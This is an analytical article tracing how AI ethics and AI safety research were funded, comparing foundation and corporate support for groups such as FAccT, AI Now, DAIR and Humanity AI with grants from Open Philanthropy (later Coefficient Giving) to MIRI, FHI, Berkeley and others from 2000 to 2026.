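*FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) gives the conference's accounts for that year. Sponsors gave $365,000, 71 percent of it from companies and 29 percent from foundations. DeepMind, Sony AI, Amazon and Luminate (a foundation linked to Omidyar) each gave $75,000. Sponsorship covered nearly half of the conference's costs, and registration fees covered less than a quarter.

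The conference's executive committee had asked Barocas and Hildebrandt to consider whether the conference should take money only from foundations. They pointed out that many foundations get their money from fortunes made in the technology industry, and may hold shares in the companies whose sponsorship the conference would be refusing. A conference that relied on foundations might also take grants away from civil society groups, which have fewer other sources of funding. They saw some merit in treating sponsorship as a tax on the companies that cause the problems. But they also listed many risks of sponsorship, including that companies could shape the research agenda and become hard to refuse. A quarter of the steering committee's 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsored conferences.

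Critics thought corporate influence had already damaged FAccT. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) gave the example of a 2021 conference paper about hiring software made by Pymetrics. The paper reported an audit that Pymetrics had paid for and helped to scope, and four of its eight authors worked at the company. Young and colleagues argued that by accepting the paper, FAccT had lent its authority to the company's own account of itself.

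FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* now has the steering committee vet possible sponsors before anyone approaches them. The conference still takes company money.

### The institutes turn to foundations

*AI Now Institute*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch, lists Microsoft Research, DeepMind and several foundations among the institute's past funders, citing the institute's own website. Since mid-2022 the institute has operated independently, with money from foundations and none from companies.

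Data & Society stopped taking grants from Microsoft five years before it adopted a formal policy on gifts in January 2020. Some company money may still have reached it indirectly. Its list of funders for 2018 includes the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that began with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, according to the nonprofit's *Transparency and Governance*.

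Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) relied on foundations from the start. She launched it on 2 December 2021, a year after leaving Google, to do research away from the influence of large technology companies. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) names its funders as the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021) reports that they supplied an initial budget of $3.7 million. The following March, the Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) announced nearly $200,000 more for DAIR and $300,000 for Black in AI, a group that works to increase the number of black researchers in the field.

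Ford, MacArthur and Open Society have each supported all three institutes, so an ethics researcher who wanted to avoid company money had fairly few funders to ask.

### Humanity AI

The largest commitment came much later, on 14 October 2025, when ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative that Omidyar Network (2025) said it would co-chair with MacArthur. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the other members as the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. The members make their own grants in line with the initiative's aims, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund. The announcement does not show how the $500 million is divided between those grants and the fund.

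Not all of this money should be counted as funding for AI ethics research. The foundations chose five subjects: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. A grant to protect illustrators from having their work copied or to help schools decide whether to use chatbots would fit these subjects.

The first grants better indicate how much the field itself may receive. In February 2026, MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* announced $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and $500,000 for Data & Society. In May, Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reported $8 million in grants from the pooled fund, including $500,000 each for AI Now and DAIR. Data & Society would lead a $3 million programme to involve the public in decisions about AI. The three institutes were due to receive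 or manage $6.5 million of the $18 million in these two rounds. Other recipients included the Brookings Institution, the London School of Economics and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists.

The remaining $10 million in Ford's headline was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched on 10 September for community-led projects in education, work and the arts. Applications were due by 21 October. Humanity AI particularly wanted applicants who had not seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI, so established fairness researchers will probably get little of the money. The initiative still listed ten founding members and a total of $500 million.

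### Comparison with effective-altruist money

Nobody has a total for AI ethics funding to compare with Open Philanthropy's grants. The published amounts up to 2022 come to about $53 million. This includes the full $27 million of the 2017 fund, Data & Society's early grants, the initial budget for DAIR, the two Rockefeller grants and the 2022 conference sponsorship. It also includes a $20 million programme on fairness in AI that Amazon and the National Science Foundation sponsored jointly, which Abdalla and Abdalla mention. Open Philanthropy alone had given $330 million to AI safety by 2023, about six times as much.

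That ratio certainly exaggerates the difference. The $53 million leaves out academic salaries, Microsoft's gifts to Data & Society, most of what AI Now received, and ordinary government research grants. Some of these could be large, and there is no good way to estimate them. The $330 million also leaves out safety researchers' salaries from universities and companies.

Individual grants are easier to compare. In January 2017, five donors announced their $27 million fund for the whole of AI ethics and governance. Two months later, Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI. DAIR's starting budget was about an eighth of that grant. An ethics researcher could reasonably conclude that AI safety had far more money, even without knowing either field's total.

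The funding explanation fits the order of events less well, because Microsoft and then the foundations were funding Data & Society before Open Philanthropy started on AI in 2015. The first really large ethics fund came in 2017, and a defender of the origin version could argue that alarm about AI risk prompted it. That may be partly true of Hoffman, who is not listed among Data & Society's earlier funders. But Knight and Omidyar had supported the institute since 2014, and the fund's stated concerns were the familiar ones about bias and hidden decisions. If alarm about AI risk helped bring in Hoffman's $10 million, the ethics field gained from it.

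Almost none of the identifiable money came from effective altruists. Data & Society's list of donors does not include Open Philanthropy, EA Funds or the FTX Future Fund in any year from 2013 to 2024. The list is not quite conclusive, because it includes anonymous donors in five of those years and a community foundation that may have been passing on another donor's gift. Still, the two fields seem to have drawn on largely separate groups of donors, which is evidence against the distraction argument's assumption that they shared a fixed pool of money.

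## Who funded work on AI risk before effective-altruist grants were large?

Two small institutes did most of the early work on AI risk. The older was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its original purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. Over the next three years or so, Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute's focus gradually shifted from building such a machine to working out how anyone could build one safely. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

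It began accepting donations in April 2001. Peter Thiel first supported it in December 2005, when he offered to match other people's gifts up to $100,000, and donors gave enough to claim the full amount. Five years later, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans made a similar offer of up to $125,000.

The Thiel Foundation has given the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) a total of $1,627,000, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. Thiel appears to have stopped giving in this area after 2015, based on Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, so all of this was early money. Spread evenly over ten years, it would have covered about a sixth of MIRI's 2014 spending and probably a larger share of its earlier budgets. Tallinn's total is almost the same, at $1,631,447, but some of it may be recent.

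Many of the other donors were individuals. Several of the larger donors first came across the institute through a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010. The budget was small enough that a single theft mattered. In 2009 two former employees took $118,803, more than Thiel had given in the first match.

The charity evaluator GiveWell considered the institute and turned it down. GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky spoke to the institute's staff in February 2011 and then corresponded about it with Tallinn. In May 2012 Karnofsky published an essay explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it.

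### Oxford

The other institute, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), had a much richer patron. As Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, its largest gift up to then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a small part of the money to start FHI, which began with three other researchers.

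*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), written by one of the institute's first researchers, describes its early finances. The Martin School at Oxford provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million over the next two years. Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid £900,000 for research on whether insurers were all relying on the same flawed models of catastrophe. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg puts the shares for 2005 to 2016 at 60 percent from the Martin School, 20 percent from Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. These add up to 100 percent, so they must leave out the European Union's money for an early project on human enhancement and the large AI grants of 2015.

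Little of the first money went to AI. In its early years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, for instance with drugs that improve memory. Its members had discussed the dangers of AI for years, but the subject became a core part of their academic research only after Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival in 2009 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, and hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. AI risk therefore became a core part of Oxford's academic research several years after FHI was founded.

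### A book, a conference and $10 million

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which grew out of a chapter, was published in 2014. It argued that high intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour, and that a machine much cleverer than people would probably be dangerous unless its makers designed it to be safe. The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. It also drew a backlash, but Sandberg writes that FHI's income rose substantially after the book's success.

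The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new and almost entirely volunteer organisation led by the physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for all of it, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The organisers kept journalists out so that people would speak freely.

The programme covered more than runaway AI. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists four main sessions. One was about AI's effects on jobs and the economy, and another was about law and ethics, including who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. The other two were about how and when people might build human-level AI, and whether such a machine might then improve itself very rapidly. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke in the session on rapid self-improvement, and Yudkowsky was on its panel.

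Hardt and Barocas had held their fairness workshop in Montreal three weeks earlier. The caption to FLI's group photograph lists all 79 people who came to Puerto Rico. Hardt and Barocas are not among them, nor are any of the Montreal speakers O'Neil described. The attendees included economists, lawyers and philosophers, but not the people who were testing software for discrimination. Open Philanthropy had not yet funded any AI research, so its grants cannot explain their absence.

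Musk announced a gift of $10 million to FLI on 15 January 2015. He said he gave it because leading AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Musk advised, said most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015).

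### What the first round covered

FLI invited applications, and nearly 300 teams asked for a total of $105 million. On 1 July 2015 it announced 37 winners. The total awarded is a little uncertain. FLI's annual report gives $7.1 million, but the grants it lists add up to $6.7 million, and Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. Most of the money came from Musk, though Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. Musk's other $4 million was for later grants.

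More than a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a new AI policy research centre, which Oxford would run with Cambridge. The largest research grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley for work on how a machine might come to share human values. This is part of the problem of alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people want. MIRI received $250,000, about 4 percent of the total, for its work on alignment.

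Five of the grants dealt with more immediate social questions:

| Recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Wellman, Michigan | Threats from AI to the financial system | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Peter Asaro, The New School | Legal liability for harm by autonomous machines | $116,974 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | Taxes and subsidies as the economy becomes automated | $76,318 |
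| Moshe Vardi, Rice | A meeting in Washington on the future of work | $69,000 |

These total about $600,000, or 9 percent of the round. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon also received $200,000 to make robots explain their decisions, a project that would have fit well in the transparency part of FAT/ML. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, presented economic effects, autonomous weapons and superintelligence as parts of one research programme.

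None of the 37 titles mentions discrimination. FLI's reviewers may not have wanted such projects, or nobody may have proposed one. The rejected applications are not public, so there is no way to check.

### How much was there to spend?

The best estimates for these years are by Sebastian Farquhar, who published them on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism in February 2017. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) reprints them. Farquhar counted the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligent machines. Here are the totals and the largest items, in millions of dollars:

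| Year | Total | MIRI | FHI, including the new centre | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2015 | 3.28 | 1.65 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 2016 | 6.56 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 2017 (forecast) | 10.5 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.10 |

In 2014 the two institutes made up the whole field, as Farquhar defined it. Two years later more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety, though many of these programmes consisted of a single FLI grant.

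Farquhar tried to record money when people spent it rather than when a donor promised it. For the FLI grants, Farquhar assumed that the winners spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. Russell's $342,727 therefore counts as about $130,000 in 2016 and $110,000 in 2017, and Musk's gift hardly affects the total for the year he made it.

The company figures are much rougher. Farquhar asked around about how much time researchers at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI spent on safety, then counted $300,000 a year for each full-time person. A researcher who moved from a charity to OpenAI could then add about ten times as much to the total for the same work, so spending may have grown faster than research. The 2015 figure includes $150,000 for OpenAI, which opened only that December.

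Farquhar called the 2017 forecast "a very loose guess". It appears to include $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. The centre had already spent $920,000 in 2015, but the earlier totals count almost none of that. About a quarter of the forecast increase may therefore come from counting an existing organisation for the first time.

Farquhar's figures also include a category called "AI ethics", which could mislead anyone comparing the two fields. It lists nothing for 2014 and 2015, about $170,000 for 2016 and $1.1 million for 2017. These sums cover projects such as a Duke University attempt to program moral judgment into machines, an Oxford code of ethics for AI researchers, and work on values at a new centre in Cambridge. They don't include Data & Society or FAT/ML. Farquhar deliberately excluded near-term policy and work on auditing or transparency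 by people outside the safety community. Even FLI's grants to Roff, Asaro and Vardi are missing, presumably for the same reason.

The zero for 2014 covers only the safety community's own spending, not the budget of fairness research. Known grants to Data & Society from around that time totaled about $900,000, excluding the education project. Some of those grants ran for several years, so the total isn't exactly comparable to annual spending. Still, neither field had much money in 2014, and these figures don't show the large gap that critics later complained about.

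### Which came first, the field or the money?

If EA money is counted narrowly, the origin version of the claim fails for AI safety as well as for AI ethics. The Singularity Institute was almost 15 years old when Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant, and EA Funds and the FTX Future Fund came later. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2015 round, but under Farquhar's assumptions almost none of the researchers had spent any of that money before 2016. By then the field had two institutes, a bestselling book, a major conference and a $10 million donor.

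The broad count gives the origin version only limited support. Thiel's first match came more than five years after Yudkowsky and the Atkinses had founded the Singularity Institute, and FHI started with money from James Martin, whom neither count includes. The broad count does support a weaker claim, that these donors helped the field grow. Tallinn paid for the Puerto Rico conference, and Musk paid for most of the grants that spread AI safety from two institutes to dozens of university departments. Without their money, the field might have stayed tiny for several more years. But this supports only half of the origin version, since neither donor funded fairness research, which already had its own meetings and funders.

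All of this dates effective altruism by its name and its grant-making bodies, which may be the wrong way to date it, because a group can exist for years before it agrees on a name. According to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the term by vote on 3 December 2011. The term took time to spread. In 2012 Jeff Kaufman, a member of the movement, was still leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving" in *A Name for a Movement?*. He did not record that people had settled on "Effective Altruism" until February 2013.

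The people who voted were familiar with AI risk. MacAskill's list of them in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* includes Toby Ord, who was a senior researcher at FHI and had co-founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their income. Nick Beckstead, who was writing reports with FHI's staff by 2014, is also on it. In the United States, many of the Singularity Institute's recruits came from LessWrong, Yudkowsky's web forum, which dates from 2009 and was popular with people who later joined the effective altruism movement. On this view, the early institutes were part of effective altruism before it had a name, so it makes little sense to ask whether EA money arrived before or after them.

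That is a good argument about the people, at least from about 2011, and by 2015 it applies to some of the donors too. When MIRI's director appealed for money on the movement's forum (Soares 2015), the campaign raised $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400. Nobody knows how many of the donors considered themselves effective altruists, but a good share probably did.

The earlier and larger donors are much harder to count as effective altruists. Martin funded a school of institutes at Oxford to study the problems of the century, and Amlin was interested in insurance models. Thiel began giving six years before the vote on the name, and did not speak at an effective-altruist conference until 2013. GiveWell, which has a stronger claim than any of these donors to have been part of the early movement, refused to recommend the Singularity Institute in 2012. Some effective altruists also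 saw Musk's $10 million as money from outside the movement. Gaensbauer (2016), in *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, quotes one of them, Topher Hallquist, who had become cautious about giving to AI safety organisations, partly because Musk's gift had made it harder to find any that needed more money.

A shared circle of friends also does not show that the money came first. Sandberg says that effective altruists took the idea of existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential, from FHI among others, and that FHI learned from them to choose topics where it could make the most difference. Much of the early interest in AI was older than either and came from transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to an online transhumanist group before FHI existed. This fits Gebru and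 Torres's account of a shared ideology better than it fits an account based on grants. If the early institutes count as effective altruism, the movement was interested in AI for a decade or more before it had much money to spend on it.

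## When did effective-altruist AI grants become large, and what did they pay for?

Coefficient Giving says it began working on AI safety in 2015, when it was called Open Philanthropy. It made one AI grant that year, giving $1,186,000 in August to the Future of Life Institute's grant round, which Elon Musk mostly funded. The first large effective-altruist grant for AI came a year later, in 2016.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains how the funder chose that sum. Open Philanthropy had named AI risk as a priority cause in March 2015, and its staff then read the applications to the institute's round with help from a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Musk had capped his contribution at $6 million and wanted it spread evenly over three years, which made it hard to use in full if any projects were shorter. In about May, Open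 Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. In late June, Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the panel's final meeting and chose an amount that would pay for every proposal the panel thought among the strongest.

The funder also disclosed its staff's ties to the applicants. One staff member had worked at FHI, another had run MIRI, and two more shared a house with MIRI's current director. This social circle was already several years old in 2015, when the funding was new.

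### The first large grants

Open Philanthropy announced that AI would be a "major priority for 2016", though it warned that it might spend the year preparing rather than giving. In August 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy considered Russell more focused on the risks it worried about than any other mainstream academic of similar standing. It had been studying how donors build new fields, and thought the donors who succeeded had very often funded academic centres.

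Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, spread over ten years. He estimated that the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually $7 million a year. The new grant averaged $1.1 million a year, which was very large for the field but less than the centre could use. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a centre without substantial new money. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million or more, but competition for those grants was stiff and the decision was months away. Of all the early grants, this one may be the most likely to have created something that would not otherwise have existed, at least not that year.

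Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 "despite our strong reservations" about the institute's research, after arranging reviews of five papers or results that MIRI considered its best. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* records a further $3,750,000 over three years, awarded in 2017. That is $1.25 million a year, more than half of what Farquhar had forecast MIRI would spend in 2017.

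Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* puts the AI total for 2016 at about $11 million. Apart from Berkeley and MIRI, the main recipients were the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, with $2.4 million, and FHI, with about $2 million. AI was still a fairly small part of the funder's work. It recommended over $100 million in grants that year, including about $21 million for pandemic prevention, $20 million for criminal justice reform and $15 million for farm animal welfare.

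In 2017 AI moved from fourth place among these causes to first, with about $40 million. Karnofsky reports in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that $30 million of this went to OpenAI. Another $6.5 million went to three technical projects, at MIRI, Berkeley and Stanford. Without the OpenAI grant, the total would have been about $10 million, slightly less than the year before, so the whole increase came from that one grant.

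Open Philanthropy was also one of many donors to AI. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, from March 2019, cites a *Chronicle of Philanthropy* count of $583 million in gifts to AI of all kinds since 2015. Open Philanthropy's $52 million from 2015 to 2017 is less than a tenth of that. Much of the rest came from technology companies, car companies and rich individuals such as Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, and paid for developing or teaching AI. Fairness researchers therefore had better-funded colleagues whose work was closer to their own than AI safety was.

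The next jump in grant size came in January 2019, when a policy grant of $55 million over five years, almost twice the size of the OpenAI grant, launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET's analysts advise the US government on AI and other new technologies.

Open Philanthropy renewed the Berkeley centre's first grant in January 2021, the year it was due to run out. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the amount as $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year, more than double the original rate. According to the entry, the amount was updated in April 2024, so totals for 2021 can differ slightly depending on when they were calculated.

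### The totals by year

The following table combines several sources, because the funder has changed how it reports its giving. All the figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year | AI grants | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | One grant |
| 2016 | about 11 | Grants recommended |
| 2017 | about 40 | Grants recommended |
| 2018–2021 | about 160 in total | Estimate, in 2020 dollars |
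| 2022 | about 72 | Published grants |
| 2023 | about 46 | Published grants |
| 2024 | 168 | Commitments, including field-building |
| 2025 | 351 | Commitments, including field-building |
| 2026 | over 1,000 | The funder's forecast |

Open Philanthropy's AI grants from 2018 to 2021 came to an estimated $160 million, of which CSET and the Berkeley renewal account for about $67 million. The estimate is based on *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022), which fits a straight line to the inflation-adjusted yearly totals of 107 grants from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by $9.3 million a year and reaches about $96 million in 2025, in 2020 dollars, which puts it at about $31 million in 2018. A line fitted this way passes through the average at the middle year, so the grants must have averaged about $31 million a year, or about $216 million over the seven years. Subtracting the first three years leaves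 about $160 million.

The rows up to 2023 add up to $330 million, the same total Campos and Schiff give. This gives some support to the estimate, though rounding probably makes the two totals look closer than they are.

Inflation changes the early figures by only a few percent, while the annual total has grown more than 800-fold. The timing of the grants matters more. The table counts a five-year grant entirely in its first year, so it includes much of the money well before researchers had it available to spend. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended about $40 million in grants, while Farquhar forecast that the whole safety field would spend $10.5 million that year. A graph of these totals also fluctuates more than the recipients' budgets did. Berkeley's centre, for instance, appears as two spikes five years apart, but it had money throughout.

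Annual giving first passed $10 million in 2016 or 2017, depending on when one counts a grant. Karnofsky counts a grant when Open Philanthropy's staff recommend it and its leaders approve, which can be months before anyone signs an agreement. His total for 2016 includes about $2 million for FHI, but Open Philanthropy's later list of policy-related grants dates that grant to 2017. Counting it in 2017 leaves about $9 million for 2016.

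Giving has almost certainly stayed above $10 million a year since 2019. The grant to CSET alone exceeded that amount in 2019, as did the Berkeley renewal in 2021. The 2020 total probably did too, since it included 17 policy-related grants and $2.3 million for doctoral students. It is unclear whether giving passed $10 million in 2018, when the main new programme cost only $1.2 million and a renewed grant to FHI covered other catastrophic risks as well as AI.

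The dates that matter for the claim that funding caused the hostility are therefore 2017, when effective altruists first gave a sum that outsiders were likely to notice, and 2019, when large sums became normal. Anyone who dates the start of the quarrel to 2015 or 2016 would have to argue that $1.2 million, or a new centre at Berkeley, was enough to cause it.

### Technical research, policy and training

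At first most of the money was for technical research. In 2016 the grants to Berkeley, Montreal and MIRI made up about $8.5 million of the $11 million, or 77 percent. Much of the rest went to FHI, where philosophers and policy researchers worked alongside technical ones.

The division for 2017 is much less certain because nobody can say exactly what OpenAI's $30 million was for. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy guesses that 35 to 90 percent of it supported work on governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. That would be $10.5 million to $27 million, so OpenAI's policy work could have received between a quarter and two-thirds of all the AI money that year. Open Philanthropy stresses that these are rough guesses with no official role in its budgets.

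The same document, from 2020, lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for AI governance. Many of the recipients were institutions that study national security, such as RAND, the Center for a New American Security and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The money was for work on "transformative AI", which the document defines as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work on more immediate issues, even by people with no interest in transformative AI, if it expected the work to improve the eventual outcome.

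Open Philanthropy had trouble deciding which AI policies to support. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or it might shift development to countries with lower standards. The document illustrates the problem with two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing, so its expected benefit is 40 units. The second has the same chance of success but also a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, which cuts its expected benefit to 20 units. Open Philanthropy had faced this kind of uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of its other work, such as technical research on alignment. It therefore put much of its early policy money into research, advice and people's careers.

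By 2022 there were enough grants to sort by purpose. The funder published 47 AI grants dated that year, and their titles suggest roughly this division:

| Purpose | Amount | Share | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $38 million | 52% | $14.5 million for projects on aligning deep learning systems |
| Policy and forecasting | $27 million | 37% | $13.3 million to MIT for research on trends in AI and their effects |
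| Training and careers | $8 million | 11% | $2 million for a programme that trains safety researchers |

The categories overlap somewhat. Nearly half of the middle row is the MIT grant, which one could reasonably call economics.

The training money began with the Open Phil AI Fellowship, for PhD students in machine learning. More than 180 people applied for the first class in 2018, and Open Philanthropy chose seven, at an estimated cost of $1,245,000 over five years, or about $178,000 each. The five classes from 2018 to 2022 cost $8.7 million, according to the amounts Open Philanthropy lists. The funder looked for students who wanted to focus their research on the large-scale, long-term effects AI might have on the world. A student who wanted to test hiring software for racial bias would have had a hard time meeting that condition.

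A smaller programme eventually trained far more people. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a 2019 grant of $250,000 for a side project by some Stanford students. The project became MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2022 Open Philanthropy was giving about $5 million a year for it through several organisations. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That figure does not show how many would have done so without the programme, since people who apply are already interested.

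The 11 percent for training leaves out a separate budget for expanding the effective altruism movement, with an emphasis on people concerned about the long-term future. In 2022 that budget was about $72 million, as much as all the AI grants together. It paid for student groups, summer programmes, scholarships and an $8.9 million shared office in Harvard Square. Some of this had little to do with AI, but the budget also included $2 million for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and paid for careers advice from an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk. If all of it counted as training for AI safety, training's share of the combined money would be 55 percent. The true share is between 11 and 55 percent, probably not very close to either.

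Berger and Oehlsen describe the same pattern from the funder's side in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They write that because nobody knew which policies would help, Open Philanthropy supported academic research, new institutions and talented people, and let them pursue their own ideas. As a result, it funded many people who disagreed about what the risks were. More recently, it has divided its AI work between finding out what the newest systems can do, developing technical and legal safeguards, and training people.

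Berger and Oehlsen also explain what the funder does not want. They often think proposed regulation of "smaller-scale harms" is too restrictive, and they are usually sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks. This gives people in AI ethics a more concrete grievance than a shortage of grants, since many of them have spent years asking for such rules. But Berger and Oehlsen wrote their essay a decade after the first AI grant, so it is weak evidence of how the money affected relations between the fields in its early years.

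### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, the main practical change was that each programme became a fund that any donor with enough money could pay into. The organisation had already directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reports that it directed over $200 million from such donors in 2025, out of more than $1 billion across all causes. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who used to provide nearly all of the money, still provide most of it.

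The AI programme grew faster than the funder's published totals suggested. In 2024, an Open Philanthropy web page listed more than 240 AI grants totalling over $370 million. The following year, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed more than 320 grants totalling over $450 million. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from late 2026, reported $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and over $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025 and more than in all the years up to 2023 combined.

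These figures are not fully consistent. The $330 million given by 2023 plus another $168 million makes almost $500 million by the end of 2024, yet the page from 2025 still listed "$450+". One likely reason is that the newer figures cover field-building as well as technical safety and security, and some field-building used to come under the separate budget for the movement. Another is that grants take time to appear in public. The best estimate of the total from 2015 to 2025 is about $850 million. If the forecast is right, the funder will commit more to AI safety in 2026 than in the previous eleven years combined.

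In July 2022 the line fitted to the early grants pointed to $105 million in 2025, and forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected $70 million. The actual figure was more than three times the higher estimate. In March 2026 Berger, Coefficient's head, wrote that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because he wanted staff to put time into creating new organisations. But two months later, a member of its AI staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that Coefficient expected to give about $1 billion.

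That post was a plea for job applicants. A new employee at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, as much as the OpenAI grant that had sharply raised the 2017 total. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Some readers doubted this, and one named five organisations that could each use another $10 million immediately. The reply was that Coefficient had recently funded some such groups, and that others were waiting for someone to have time to review them.

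Coefficient gives two main reasons for the increase. Its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donations from people who have become rich through AI, and want organisations to be ready to use the money. They have therefore made grants larger and approved them faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

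The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI, is due to receive $68 million over three years. The share for technical research rose from 27 percent in 2024 ($46 million of $168 million) to 45 percent in 2025 ($157 million of $351 million).

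On the ethics side, the nearest equivalent is Humanity AI's $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year for a much wider range of subjects, from schools to the arts. Coefficient expects to commit about ten times that annual average in 2026. People began complaining about the gap long before it grew this large.

### Other donors

Coefficient is still the largest funder of AI safety, but others are growing faster. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for eleven of them, of which these are the five largest:

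| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

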